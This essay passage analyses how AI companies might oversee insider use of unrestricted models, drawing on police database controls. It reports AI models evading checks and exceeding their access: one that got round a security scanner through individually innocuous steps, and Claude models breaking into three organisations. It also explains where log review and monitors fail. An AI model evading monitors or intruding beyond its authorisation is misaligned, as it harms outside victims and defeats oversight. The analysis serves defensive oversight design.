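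Google's engineers have found that people go around controls when the approved way doesn't work for them. Barrett and colleagues warn that staff without a good place to run tests will run them on live systems. They also describe giving people a second, more secure computer for sensitive work. In their experience, users wanted much the same features on both machines, and the arrangement was expensive and hard to maintain. A company that makes researchers use a separate computer for unrestricted models should expect the same complaint. These are practitioners' observations, without figures.

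Two inexpensive measures might help. Almost every witness in the FBI review wanted a practice system where staff could learn to write searches without risking a violation. An AI company could let new researchers practise writing requests for a harmless model and get comments from an approver. The company could also explain each refusal, so that an honest applicant knows what to fix. Barrett and colleagues point out that a malicious user can work out the rules from an explanation and write a request that satisfies them, so the explanation shouldn't be too detailed.

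### How a model differs from a database

A prompt resembles a database search, but some of the differences matter.

A prompt often reveals more about intent than a database search does, which makes review more effective. An officer who looks up a licence plate leaves one line in the log. A researcher developing an attack to sell may need twenty exchanges, asking the model to make it work on the current browser or harder to detect. The advantage is smaller for short requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the code or attack it. A careful insider will also keep her prompts short and dull because she knows the company logs them.

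The company can also strengthen the control by choosing what the researcher works on. A hacking evaluation can often use flaws that browser makers have already fixed, whereas a police database is useful only if it contains real people. Some evaluations need new flaws, because a model may have learned the old ones in training, and those evaluations deserve closer review.

Prior approval works less well for exploratory research, because a researcher may try a strange prompt just to see what happens, whereas an officer should have a reason before he searches. The allowance of 100 prompts gives her some freedom to explore without making the whole request vague, and after each one she can add a line about what she was testing. If most of her work were exploratory, the approver would have little to judge except whether to trust her, and the company would have to rely on review afterward.

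Review comes too late if the researcher can remember or copy a dangerous answer. Databases have the same problem, since an officer needs to see an address only once. Late detection is a greater weakness for models, though, because an address endangers one household, while an insider can sell a working attack to several buyers, who can each use it against thousands of computers. In evaluation 212, the attacks go straight to the test machine and the researcher sees the scores. She has to open some attacks to check that the scoring works, but the log records which ones. She does see the answers to her exploratory prompts.

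Human review is also weaker because agents' logs are so long. If each of the 3,000 attempts takes 200 commands, the evaluation produces 600,000 commands in two weeks. At 10 seconds each, reading them would take almost 1,700 hours, more than 13 times as long as writing and approving all 300 of the month's requests. Software can check every command against a list of permitted machines, but it may miss a plan spread over many steps. OpenAI described a model that got around a security scanner in a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. Reviewers need to read some runs from beginning to end, as well as individual alerts.

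The lack of an outside victim who would notice the misuse is probably a worse weakness. In the police cases, women who noticed that an officer was following them exposed much of the misuse. The target of an AI-assisted attack may notice nothing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. But Claude models broke into three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed. Even a victim who detects an attack cannot know that an employee used an unrestricted model to write it.

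The company can partly make up for this by testing its reviewers. If it adds ten staged improper sessions to a month's log and the reviewers read all ten but recognise only four, their sensitivity is about 40 per cent, although ten sessions are too few for a precise figure. Without complaints from victims, the company has few other ways to find out that its reviewers are missing most of the misuse. If a real insider hides misuse more skilfully than the people who wrote the staged sessions, the test will make the reviewers look better than they are.

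Finally, the company is auditing itself, which weakens every step from approval to sanction. The FBI has to satisfy Justice Department lawyers and a court, and reporters can sometimes obtain police search logs through public records requests. An AI company can keep its logs secret and decide whether a senior researcher's explanation is good enough. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic was discussing a review of its own incidents with METR. In both cases, the AI company called in outsiders after its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the inquiries are mainly about how the models behaved. No AI company is publicly known to have an outsider who regularly reads what its staff ask unrestricted models to do.
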